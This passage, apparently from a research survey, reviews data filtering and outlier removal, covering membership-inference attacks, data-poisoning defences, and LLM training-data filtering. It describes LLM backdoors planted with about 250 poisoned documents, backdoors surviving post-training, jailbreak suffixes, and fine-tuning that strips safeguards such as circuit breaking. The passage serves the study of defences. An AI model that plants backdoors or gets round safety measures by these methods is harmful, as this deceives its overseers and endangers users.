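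The thesis suggests that many of the deleted pairs were slight rewordings of one another. These pairs encouraged the model to rely on shortcuts, but also taught it that small changes in wording often don't change the answer. Lee and colleagues' result with photographs is consistent with this, since deleting the easiest CIFAR-10 images lowered robust accuracy.

The deleted pairs also helped with the harder pairs that were retained. Adding 90,000 deleted pairs to a training set of 90,000 retained ones raised accuracy on retained test pairs by 17.78 points. Doubling the training data probably accounts for some of that gain.

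Sachdeva then tried repairing the easy pairs instead of deleting them, replacing words as an attacker would. In one pair, "two men" working on a roof became "two boys". Training on the repaired pairs made the model considerably more robust, and it still did well on sentence pairs from other sources.

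## Attacks on models whose outliers have been removed

Robust accuracy measures how well a trained network withstands attackers who alter its inputs. Other attackers try to find out which data a network was trained on, or tamper with the data before training. Security researchers have tried removing outliers to defend against both kinds of attack. In their privacy experiments, they also tracked what happens to the training examples that remain, which researchers have mostly not done in robustness experiments.

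### Finding out what a network trained on

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training set. This does harm when membership is private, for instance when every training record comes from a patient with the same disease. The attack works because a network usually gives more confident answers on examples it has trained on. The difference tends to be largest for examples with high memorisation values, so unusual images are the most exposed.

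*The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) tests whether deleting the images most exposed to a privacy attack protects the rest. The attack tries to infer whether a network was trained on a given image. It needs many other networks, each trained on a random half of the dataset, so that some have trained on the image and others have not. For each of these two groups, it fits a normal distribution to the gap between the two highest logits on that image. It then checks which distribution better explains the gap in the network under attack.

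The researchers trained 200,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and ranked all 50,000 images by how often the attack succeeded on them. They deleted the 5,000 images on which it succeeded most often, many of them atypical and some mislabelled, and repeated the procedure on the other 45,000. Clean accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

With its threshold set to wrongly flag only 0.01% of the images outside the training set, the attack correctly identified 1.5% of the images inside it. Nearly all of these successes came from the 5,000 most exposed images, and among the other 45,000 the rate was only 0.1%. Deleting the 5,000 and retraining should therefore have cut the attack's success rate to 0.1%, but it fell only to 0.6%.

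At a rate of 1.5%, an attack on a network trained on 25,000 images correctly identifies about 375 of them, with two or three false alarms. After the deletion, a network trained on half of the remaining images should have exposed 22 or 23 of them, but it exposed about 135. Removal cut the total by more than half, but it made the images that stayed in the dataset about six times as exposed as before. Carlini and colleagues call this the privacy onion effect, because peeling off one layer of outliers exposes the next. They also found it on CIFAR-100.

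### Explanations that did not hold

Carlini and colleagues computed the scores twice, from separate batches of 100,000 networks, to check whether noise in the ranking could explain this pattern. Unreliable scores would have made the 5,000 deleted images a partly random selection and left some equally exposed images in the data. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9998, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same.

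Deleting 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before, and so did deleting the 5,000 safest ones. This suggests that shrinking the training set does not by itself make the remaining images easier to identify. Many of the robustness experiments lack such a random-removal control.

CIFAR-10 also contains many near-duplicates. A network that has trained on one copy will be confident about the other, so outliers that have near-duplicates can be missed. The researchers deleted 5,275 duplicates, repeated the experiment and got the same result.

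The last possible explanation was that a network has room to memorise only so many images, so deleting some frees room for others. To test this, the researchers replaced the 5,000 deleted images with 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100. A network can fit such images only by memorising them, so they should have used up the freed room and protected the remaining images, but they made hardly any difference.

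The researchers also tried deleting 100 examples at a time and recomputing the scores after each step, and the final result was almost the same as when they deleted all 5,000 at once.

### Support vectors and hidden neighbours

Carlini and colleagues compare the effect to a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary in the middle of the widest gap between two classes. Only the points nearest the boundary, called support vectors, determine where it lies, so the boundary reveals information about those points. Suppose one class has points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and the other has points at 5, 8 and 9. The boundary is at 4, halfway between 3 and 5. Deleting those two points moves the boundary to 4.5, halfway between 1 and 8, so it now reveals information about 1 and 8 instead.

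Deep networks work differently, but measurements show a similar dependence on close neighbours. The researchers chose ten images that had become much more exposed and had no duplicates. They measured the attack's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for an attack that is always right. Deleting all 5,000 outliers had raised the average advantage on these images from 0.42 to 0.80. For each image, deleting only the 25 training images that protected it most produced more than half of that rise. The same treatment raised the advantage on ten randomly chosen images only from 0.34 to 0.42.

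So a handful of similar outliers had been hiding each newly exposed image. This would explain why the CIFAR-100 images, which did not resemble anything in CIFAR-10, gave no protection. Deleting one of two valid examples in the same rare style would likewise expose the other, since it would then be the only example of its kind.

Each deletion could expose somebody else, which is a problem for companies that delete personal data on request. The people who feel most exposed may be the most likely to ask. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could even choose which deletions to request to expose a particular person.

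### Later tests of the onion effect

*The Impact of Generalization Techniques on the Interplay Among Privacy, Utility* (2024) reports removing three layers of outliers and training a new network after each removal. Newly vulnerable images kept appearing, and accuracy fell.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect even when the deleted examples were not chosen as outliers. One attack recognised about 80% of the retained CIFAR-10 images as training data before the deletion and more than 90% after retraining. This seems to conflict with Carlini and colleagues' finding that random deletion changes almost nothing. However, these percentages leave out false alarms, so some of the increase may come from the attack flagging more images of every kind. Carlini and colleagues held false alarms to one in 10,000, which makes their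 comparison more reliable.

*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) discusses privacy tests under European guidelines on anonymisation and concludes that a test result that looks safe may no longer hold when the data changes. It cites work by Hayes and colleagues on approximate unlearning, in which developers adjust the trained model instead of retraining it. With two recent methods, leakage increased for more than half of the remaining records.

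*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) provides a counterexample on MNIST, combining a filter with differentially private training, which limits memorisation. After filtering, the most exposed remaining image was much less exposed than a test example planted to measure the worst case had been before filtering. The onion effect therefore depends on how developers train the model, and may occur only when training does not limit memorisation.

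### Whether robustness has an onion effect

The onion effect is a finding about privacy. An image is exposed if its presence in the training set noticeably changes the network's output. A corner case need not be exposed. For example, a plain handwritten "1" that is easy to perturb into another class gets a confident answer whether or not the network has trained on that image.

No published study appears to have repeated the design to measure robustness. Doing so would be straightforward but would take a lot of computation. Researchers would estimate the robustness radius of every training image, delete the 5,000 images with the smallest radii, and train new networks on the rest. They would then compare each remaining image's radius before and after the deletion. If many radii had shrunk, removal would have created new corner cases.

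The closest existing evidence is the decline in robust accuracy that Lee and colleagues found after deleting more than 10,000 hard images. New corner cases and the loss of data could both have contributed, and an average over test images cannot separate their effects. They also found that adversarial training seems to memorise more hard examples as the attack limit grows. The number of layers in a robustness onion, if there is one, would then depend on both the data and the strength of the attack.

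The support vector machine gives a reason to doubt that the effect carries over directly. In the example above, the nearest remaining point was 3 units from the boundary before the deletion and 3.5 afterwards. Deletion can change which remaining point is nearest, but it can never shrink the distance to the nearest one, because the classifier makes that distance as large as the remaining points allow.

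Removing the points makes the model less robust on new inputs that resemble them. An input at 5 was 1 unit from the old boundary and is only 0.5 from the new one, and an input at 4.2 is now on the wrong side. An input at 3, however, is half a unit farther from the boundary than before. This looks less like the onion effect than like Lee and colleagues' experiments, in which networks withstood almost no attacks on the hard images they had not trained on. But a deep network does not place its boundary by such a simple rule, so only the experiment could settle the question.

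### Removing planted examples

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three aims: lowering accuracy in general, causing errors on particular inputs, and installing a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a certain trigger.

In principle, the case for removing outliers is strongest when they are poisoned examples, because these teach the model something false and deleting them loses nothing of value. But whether an example is an outlier depends on the rest of the data, some of which the poisoner controls.

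Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out when an outlier filter can guarantee a limit on the damage. They studied attacks that aim to lower accuracy in general, and defenders who first delete outliers and then train a support vector machine. Their filter deletes examples that are too far from the centre of their class, either in any direction or along the line that joins the two class centres. If the attacker adds planted examples equal to a share a of the clean data, the average training loss on the clean data is at most

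min over θ of [ average clean loss + a × largest loss on any example that passes the filter ]

where both losses are those of the classifier with parameters θ. For example, suppose that some classifier has an average clean loss of 0.02, that planted examples equal 30% of the clean data, and that no example that passes the filter has a loss above 0.2. The limit is then 0.08. If an example with a loss of 3 can pass the filter, the same classifier guarantees only 0.92. A filter is therefore useful to the extent that everything it lets through is nearly harmless.

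Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class centres, which no real defender would know. They tested it on MNIST images of 1s and 7s and on photographs of dogs and fish, with planted examples equal to 30% of the clean data. Their theoretical upper bound on test error was 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs, and none of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%.

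A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that includes the planted examples. With up to 5% planted, the guarantee remained useful. With 30%, the planted examples shifted the estimated centres so far that harmful examples passed the filter. Test error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the photographs.

On IMDB film reviews, planted reviews equal to 3% of the data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even when the filter used the true centres. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, which gives an attacker many more ways to plant reviews that stay within the filter's limits.

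The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, because the proof requires a convex loss, meaning one where training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The proof also assumes that removing outliers from the clean data hardly changes the model. Feldman's theory gives reason to doubt this for data with many rare kinds of examples, where the filter itself would add errors that the guaranteed limit does not include.

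### Planted images that look ordinary

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, tested outlier filtering on a deep network. They planted CIFAR-10 images that were correctly labeled and only slightly altered, to make the network misclassify one chosen test image. The table compares the filter with removing images at random.

| Images removed | Filter: planted / sound | Random removal: planted / sound |
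|---|---|---|
| 500 | 248 / 252 | 200 / 300 |
| 1,000 | 467 / 533 | 400 / 600 |

The 2,000 planted images made up 4% of the training set. The figures for random removal imply that 40% of the images the filter examined were planted, as they would be if all 2,000 were in one class of 5,000. If so, the larger removal left more than 1,500 of them in the training set. The filter did little better than chance because the network's internal representations of planted images were distributed much like those of clean ones.

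If a dataset contains planted images that look normal, an outlier filter may keep them and delete rare valid images that look suspicious.

Differentially private training did limit the attack, but Geiping and colleagues had to give up more than 20 percentage points of clean accuracy to push the attack's success rate below 15%.

Manual inspection is not a reliable substitute. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of planted images with altered pixels and correct labels. The study also tested five common filtering criteria on CIFAR-10. None was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

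### Filters with more information

Han and colleagues' own method, SAGE, starts from a few examples that an expert has already confirmed as planted or clean. It uses a network trained on a separate dataset to measure how closely every other training image resembles each of these examples. It then deletes the images that most resemble the planted ones, whether or not they are outliers.

Three of their attacks, including the one from *Witches' Brew*, targeted individual test images in CIFAR-10. In every test of these attacks, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 planted images and deleted fewer than 1,000 images (2% of the training set), and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. SAGE therefore deleted at most about 520 sound images per test, while a corner-case filter often deletes thousands. However, an expert must already have caught some of the planted images, which is hard when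 they look ordinary.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a small group of planted examples can change a model only if they reinforce one another, so they have to share some pattern. For pairs of images and text, it looks for signs of a shared pattern, such as a phrase that recurs across otherwise unrelated images, and deletes examples that rank high on several signs at once. This should help to spare a valid example that is unusual but doesn't share such a pattern with others.

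Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard deleted an average of 98.4% of the planted examples and 5.4% of the sound ones. The attack then succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 set-ups. Comparisons with equally large removals showed that the choice of examples mattered, not only their number. But the filter failed against some attacks designed with full knowledge of how it works. It also deleted sound examples from datasets that contained no planted ones. Li and colleagues note that rare but harmless examples can receive extreme scores.

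Results on text are less encouraging. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests in which three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge screened 100 planted and 5,040 sound training examples. Most versions caught none of the planted examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

### A few hundred documents among millions

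Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the strength of a poisoning attack depends much more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the training data. Researchers used to describe an attack's strength by that share, which made large language models look fairly safe because even a small share of their training text is an enormous amount to plant.

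"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" reports experiments on language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch, with proportionally more text for the larger models. Documents planted in the training data were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

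Filtering gets harder as datasets grow because the number of planted documents an attack needs stays nearly constant. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If the other documents were about as long, there were roughly 155 million of them. A filter with TraceGuard's average rates would catch 246 of the 250 planted documents, probably enough to stop the attack, but it would also delete more than eight million sound ones. Doubling the dataset would double that loss without adding any planted documents to catch. Many of the deleted documents would presumably be unusual ones, with material the model would rarely see elsewhere in its training data.

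Souly and colleagues left filtering to future work. They found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, but did not test whether one would survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors planted in the initial training text survived these stages, even though all the later data was clean. The paper recommends monitoring the deployed system's behaviour as the more practical defence, because developers cannot guarantee clean data.

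## Filtering the training text of language models

Developers usually filter web text before training a language model on it, mainly to improve the text's quality. Catching planted documents is at most a side benefit. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Mohri and colleagues, whose theory predicts that a large enough network can tolerate low-quality data, tested five standard filters on Common Crawl text.

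| Filter | What it keeps | Share of text kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a small classifier judges to be in English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages with few repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass the three filters above and some similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Pages that pass RefinedWeb, minus duplicates and pages that a classifier judges to be of low quality | 2.1% |

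Text filters, like corner-case filters, delete a lot of material that is merely unusual. A corner-case filter looks for examples that a model finds difficult or whose labels seem wrong, while a text filter tests the document itself. There are no recorded labels to check, because the model's task is to predict each token from the ones before it. The stop-word filter catches lists of spam keywords, but it also deletes parts lists, some computer code and nearly every page in Finnish. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* that automated filters can mistake useful rare documents for low-quality text.

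### Filtered text against the unfiltered web

Mohri and colleagues drew a random pool of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied each filter to it. They trained models on the whole pool and on each filtered version until more epochs stopped improving the result or they reached the limit of their computing budget. Across all their experiments, the models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters.

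They measured the loss on new text from three collections: cleaned web pages, educational web pages and synthetic texts.

With little compute, the unfiltered pool gave the worst results. Models with 15 million parameters trained on it seemed unlikely ever to catch up with those trained on four of the five filtered versions. Models with 330 million or more parameters did better on the unfiltered pool than on any filtered version after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. A billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool had the lowest loss in the comparison.

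Part of the pool's advantage is its size. DCLM-Baseline leaves only about 14 million of the 670 million tokens, so a large model soon exhausts them. Mohri and colleagues therefore also tried 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, which is more than RefinedWeb leaves, but training on the pool still gave better results. The experiment shows that a large model can learn something useful from the discarded text. It does not show how that text compares, token for token, with the text that the filters keep, because they did not train on random subsets of the pool as small as the filtered ones.

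### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues also added two kinds of junk to the pool: random strings made from 10,000 invented words, and additional web pages with their words shuffled, which amounted to up to eight times the size of the pool.

Adding either shuffled pages or random strings to the pool hurt the smallest models. At 330 million parameters and after about 11 billion tokens of training, models trained on the pool plus shuffled pages did better than models trained on the pool alone. The only exception was the version with eight times as much shuffled text as real text, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Shuffled pages still contain information, since a page about France will mention Paris whatever the order of its words. Random strings contain almost none, and the larger models trained with them did almost as well as those trained on the pool alone.

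The shuffled pages did harm predictions of the first token in a document, where the model cannot yet distinguish a shuffled page from a normal one. This fits the theory, which assumes that a network can distinguish junk from good text.

False statements in otherwise normal text should be harmful for the same reason. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough pages said so. To see how common such pages are, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge them. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1 in every subject. Planted documents are an exception, because an attacker can make them misleading while keeping them ordinary-looking.

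Junk also does more harm when it replaces good text. Guo and colleagues replaced some training sequences with random tokens and kept the length of training fixed, so the model saw less real text. They left the noise in, but first trained the model briefly on synthetic sequences with a regular structure. With 15% noise, a billion-parameter model prepared this way needed 49% less natural-text training to reach the same loss as an unprepared one.

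### Projecting to the whole web

The amount of training needed before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text rises quickly with the size of the pool. For a billion-parameter model, training on the unfiltered pool became better than training on RefinedWeb after about one epoch with a pool of 670 million tokens, three with 2 billion and ten with 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer epochs.

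Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens. They estimate that the unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb once training uses about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which is around 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs at the time and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The extrapolation is long, because the full collection is 24,000 times as large as their largest pool. They still expect filtering to matter when compute is limited.

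These results concern loss, and three question-answering benchmarks showed roughly the same trends. Mohri and colleagues did not attack the models, so the results do not show whether unfiltered text makes a model more robust. The test collections also resemble the text that filters keep, so the unfiltered pool might do even better on unusual text, such as pages in rare languages. A model with low loss can still readily produce abuse, which is one reason developers filter.

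### Keeping some toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering out abusive text makes a model easier or harder to control later. They trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for extreme content. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

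They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The main one was steering, which changes a model's activations while it generates text. They trained simple classifiers to find the directions in activation space that separate toxic text from harmless text, then pushed the activations towards the harmless side. They also tried an instruction in the prompt, fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

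The table compares models whose training data contained no 4chan posts with models whose training data contained 10%. Each toxicity cell gives scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and lower scores are better. The loss, measured on ordinary web text, shows how much each treatment damages the model's general ability.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% from 4chan | Loss, clean text only | Loss, 10% from 4chan |
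|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 / 31.15 | 49.50 / 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 / 31.00 | 29.07 / 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.27 / 28.00 | 37.62 / 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.86 / 29.67 | 27.45 / 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 / 24.83 | 16.25 / 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 / 20.41 | 8.19 / 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
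| Strong steering | 19.82 / 13.33 | 2.63 / 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan. It rose with larger shares but stayed below the clean model's.

The same steering strength raises the loss more in the model trained on toxic 4chan text than in the clean model, so comparing the two at equal strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage. Comparing treatments with similar losses is fairer. Medium steering of the 4chan model gives a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean model gives 2.88. With these treatments, the 4chan model is much less toxic on Toxigen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on the other set (14.28 against 13.33). Its advantage is clearer with weaker steering. Weak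 steering of the 4chan model gives lower toxicity on both sets, and a lower loss, than medium steering of the clean model.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs those concepts. In a small artificial network, they found that this overlap shrank as they increased the share of the rare kind of data. Simple classifiers also detected toxic text slightly better from the activations of a model trained on 4chan posts than from those of a model trained without them.

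In the main comparison, the models with 4chan posts trained on more text in total, and no model trained on the same amount of extra harmless text instead. More varied text might therefore account for part of the effect.

The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. Li and colleagues added strings to 200 harmful requests, designed to make the models comply. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of requests to the clean model and 38.5% of requests to the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be chance. Without steering, it succeeded on 80% and 82%, respectively. The benefit therefore depends on steering, which anyone who can download the model can leave out.

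### Removing hazardous knowledge

Filtering has worked better at keeping specific knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent 6.9-billion-parameter models from learning facts that could help someone make biological weapons. They measured success with questions about related but harmless biology.

O'Brien and colleagues first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words. The strict version of their filter deleted all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training set. A milder version sent flagged documents from the final phase of training to a classifier, which judged about 47% of them harmless. The strict version therefore deleted many documents that the classifier would have kept. The researchers nevertheless found no loss of general ability on standard tests, though they warn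 that deleting so much text could have effects that those tests miss.

A model could score 46% on the original four-choice questions about the missing knowledge by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also built a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it.

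The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. An attacker could fine-tune a downloadable model in the same way. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, and it failed even after fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles. Fine-tuning on those articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

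Filtering did not protect against information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, so a filtered model with a search tool could find and use information missing from its training data. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage in the prompt together.

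### How deep the ignorance goes

Later experiments on medical text suggest that some of the effect of filtering is easy to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the documents that were most medical, which made up 20% of the tokens, and trained a billion-parameter model on the rest. Fine-tuning this model on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers lowered its loss on such papers to that of a model trained on unfiltered text.

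This is about 1/3,000 of the text that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood, but the tests differ. A model can lower its loss on medical papers partly by learning how they are written, whereas answering exam questions requires knowing particular facts. The subject, the model size and the filter also differed. Resistance to fine-tuning should therefore be reported with the measure used, just as robust accuracy should be reported with the attack used.

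After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the deleted documents. Undoing this took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone. The method somewhat damaged the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject they wanted it to keep.

Filtering units smaller than whole documents also helps. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid individual medical words and phrases and kept the rest of each document. For the same loss of medical ability, this harmed the model's ability in biology less than deleting whole documents did. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. A model trained with token filtering did about as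 well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. A larger model can learn more from the text that a filter deletes, so it loses more when that text is missing. This is consistent with the finding by Mohri and colleagues that filters stop helping as models grow, because the loss is a drawback when the aim is general ability. The same loss is useful when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of one subject.

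The difference between knowledge and behaviour may also explain why keeping bad text helped with toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, so deleting those documents removes the facts. A model can learn to be abusive without precise facts, from text that no filter would flag.

Rathi and Radford tested the related worry that a model must know a subject to refuse questions about it. They trained models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with medical words hidden refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the model with hidden words only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This does not work for toxicity, because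 abuse consists largely of familiar words.

OpenAI removed harmful text, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, from the training data for *gpt-oss*, a model that anyone can download. The hard part is finding all of it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a case in which only half of the harmful samples had been identified, and filtering failed.

### Strings that a model hardly trained on

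A language model may be unable to use some entries in its vocabulary if the vocabulary was built from different text than the model was trained on. Before training, developers build a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens from the vocabulary. The usual method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. The model then learns a vector of numbers for each token from its training text. If a string is common in the tokenizer's text but almost absent from the model's training text, it can get a token whose vector stays nearly untrained.

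One such string is " davidjl", with a space at the start. When users asked GPT-4 to repeat it, the model wrote "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL", according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. The string may come from the name of a Reddit user who posted more than 160,000 times in a forum devoted to counting.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for these under-trained tokens in many models. They took the 2% of tokens whose vectors looked least trained and asked the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary met this criterion.

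The table groups some of these models by tokenizer. GPT-NeoX 20B and Pythia were trained on the same collection of text, and the other models were trained on different ones.

| Tokenizer | Model | Under-trained tokens, of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 of 993 |
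| GPT-NeoX | OLMo 7B | 178 of 993 |

The GPT-NeoX tokenizer was built from the same text collection used to train GPT-NeoX 20B and Pythia, and both models have very few under-trained tokens. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has almost 18 times as many as GPT-NeoX 20B. This is good evidence that a mismatch between the tokenizer's data and the model's training data contributes to under-trained tokens. Filtering can cause such a mismatch if developers build the tokenizer from raw text and then clean the text before training, but so can switching to different sources. None of these studies tested filtering directly by training two models with the same tokenizer, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text.

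Some under-trained tokens have causes other than filtering. Merging leaves behind fragments such as "TheNitrome", which hardly ever occurs except as part of the username "TheNitromeFan". Other tokens result from configuration errors, and in one model several came from a single document. Tokenizer design also matters. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenizers built from the same text that share 90% of their vocabulary. The one that used its remaining 10% for multi-word tokens produced far fewer under-trained tokens than the one that used it for more pieces of words.

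The case that filtering caused a model's failures looks stronger for GPT-4o, which has trouble repeating spam tokens in its own vocabulary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, found that 46.6% of its tokens with more than two Chinese characters came from pornography, gambling and similar material. GPT-4o could repeat 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens but only 54.2% of these. GPT-4 Turbo, whose vocabulary does not contain them, repeated all of these strings correctly.

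Zhang and colleagues noticed that the models often answered one spam token with another, which suggests that the models had trained on text where such tokens occur together. If OpenAI had removed the spam after building the tokenizer, that would explain the failures but not this pattern, so Zhang and colleagues assume that the spam was in the initial training text and missing only from later stages. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* also argues, from the vectors in gpt-oss, that GPT-5 trained on phrases from adult websites. A reader objected that too many other things affect the size of a vector for it to be conclusive.

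The problem persists in newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "fortawesome", the name of an icon library. One model described it as a game about building forts, but answered correctly when the name had a space in the middle. Their broader test required a model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. Llama 3.1 8B failed at least one task on 17.17% of its vocabulary, and Qwen3.8-27B on 11.86%. These figures are not comparable with those of Land and Bartolo, because a model can miscount the letters of a token it has seen many times.

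Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rules that produce the faulty tokens, so that the tokenizer would split those strings into smaller pieces. This repaired 36.82% of the faulty tokens in Llama and 40.73% in Qwen, but it broke so many working ones that the total number of failures rose in both models. Deleting the rule for "rastructure", for example, also prevented the tokenizer from forming "Infrastructure". They then kept the tokenizer unchanged and replaced each faulty token with the sequence of smaller tokens that the model handled best. Across ten models, this repaired 85.10% of the faulty tokens on average and broke no working ones.

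## When cleaning hides a weakness from the test

By also retesting the tokens that had worked before, Tang and colleagues found that their first repair for faulty tokens did more harm than good. If they had tested only the faulty tokens, the repair would have looked like a success. A test of corner-case removal can mislead in the same way if it leaves out the inputs that removal harms.

### A gain of one point and twice the errors

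In an invented example, rare inputs make up 5% of what a system receives. The table shows accuracy before and after a developer removes corner cases from the training data.

| | Common inputs | Rare inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 97% | 60% | 95.15% |
| After removal | 98% | 20% | 94.1% |

On 10,000 inputs, filtering the training data reduces errors on common inputs from 285 to 190 but doubles errors on rare inputs from 200 to 400. If the developer runs the same filter over the test set and it deletes the rare inputs there too, measured accuracy rises by one percentage point, even though the system makes 105 more errors across all 10,000 inputs.

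The filter can produce this result even if it misses some rare test inputs. Removing corner cases from the training data raises accuracy on common inputs by 1 point and lowers it on rare ones by 40, so the effects cancel when the test set has 40 common inputs for every rare one. With 9,500 common inputs, the developer sees a gain once the filter has deleted 263 of the 500 rare ones.

Even on the full test set, the loss is only about one point, which a developer might accept in exchange for more robustness. The weakness on rare inputs is visible only when their results are reported separately.

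An average robustness radius can hide the same loss. Suppose removal raises the radius from 1.0 to 1.1 on common inputs and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 on rare ones. The average over all inputs still rises by about 8%, from 0.975 to 1.05. If a researcher averages only over correctly classified inputs, the rise is about 11%, because the model now misclassifies many of the rare inputs and they are no longer counted. A weak attack adds to the problem because it can overestimate robustness more for one network than for another.

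### How well an average represents its parts

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure of how well a test's average score represents its parts, which they call harmony. Suppose a test has k parts, part i makes up a share wᵢ of it, the model's accuracy on that part is aᵢ, and its average accuracy is μ. Then

pᵢ ∝ wᵢ exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

harmony = −(1 / log k) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

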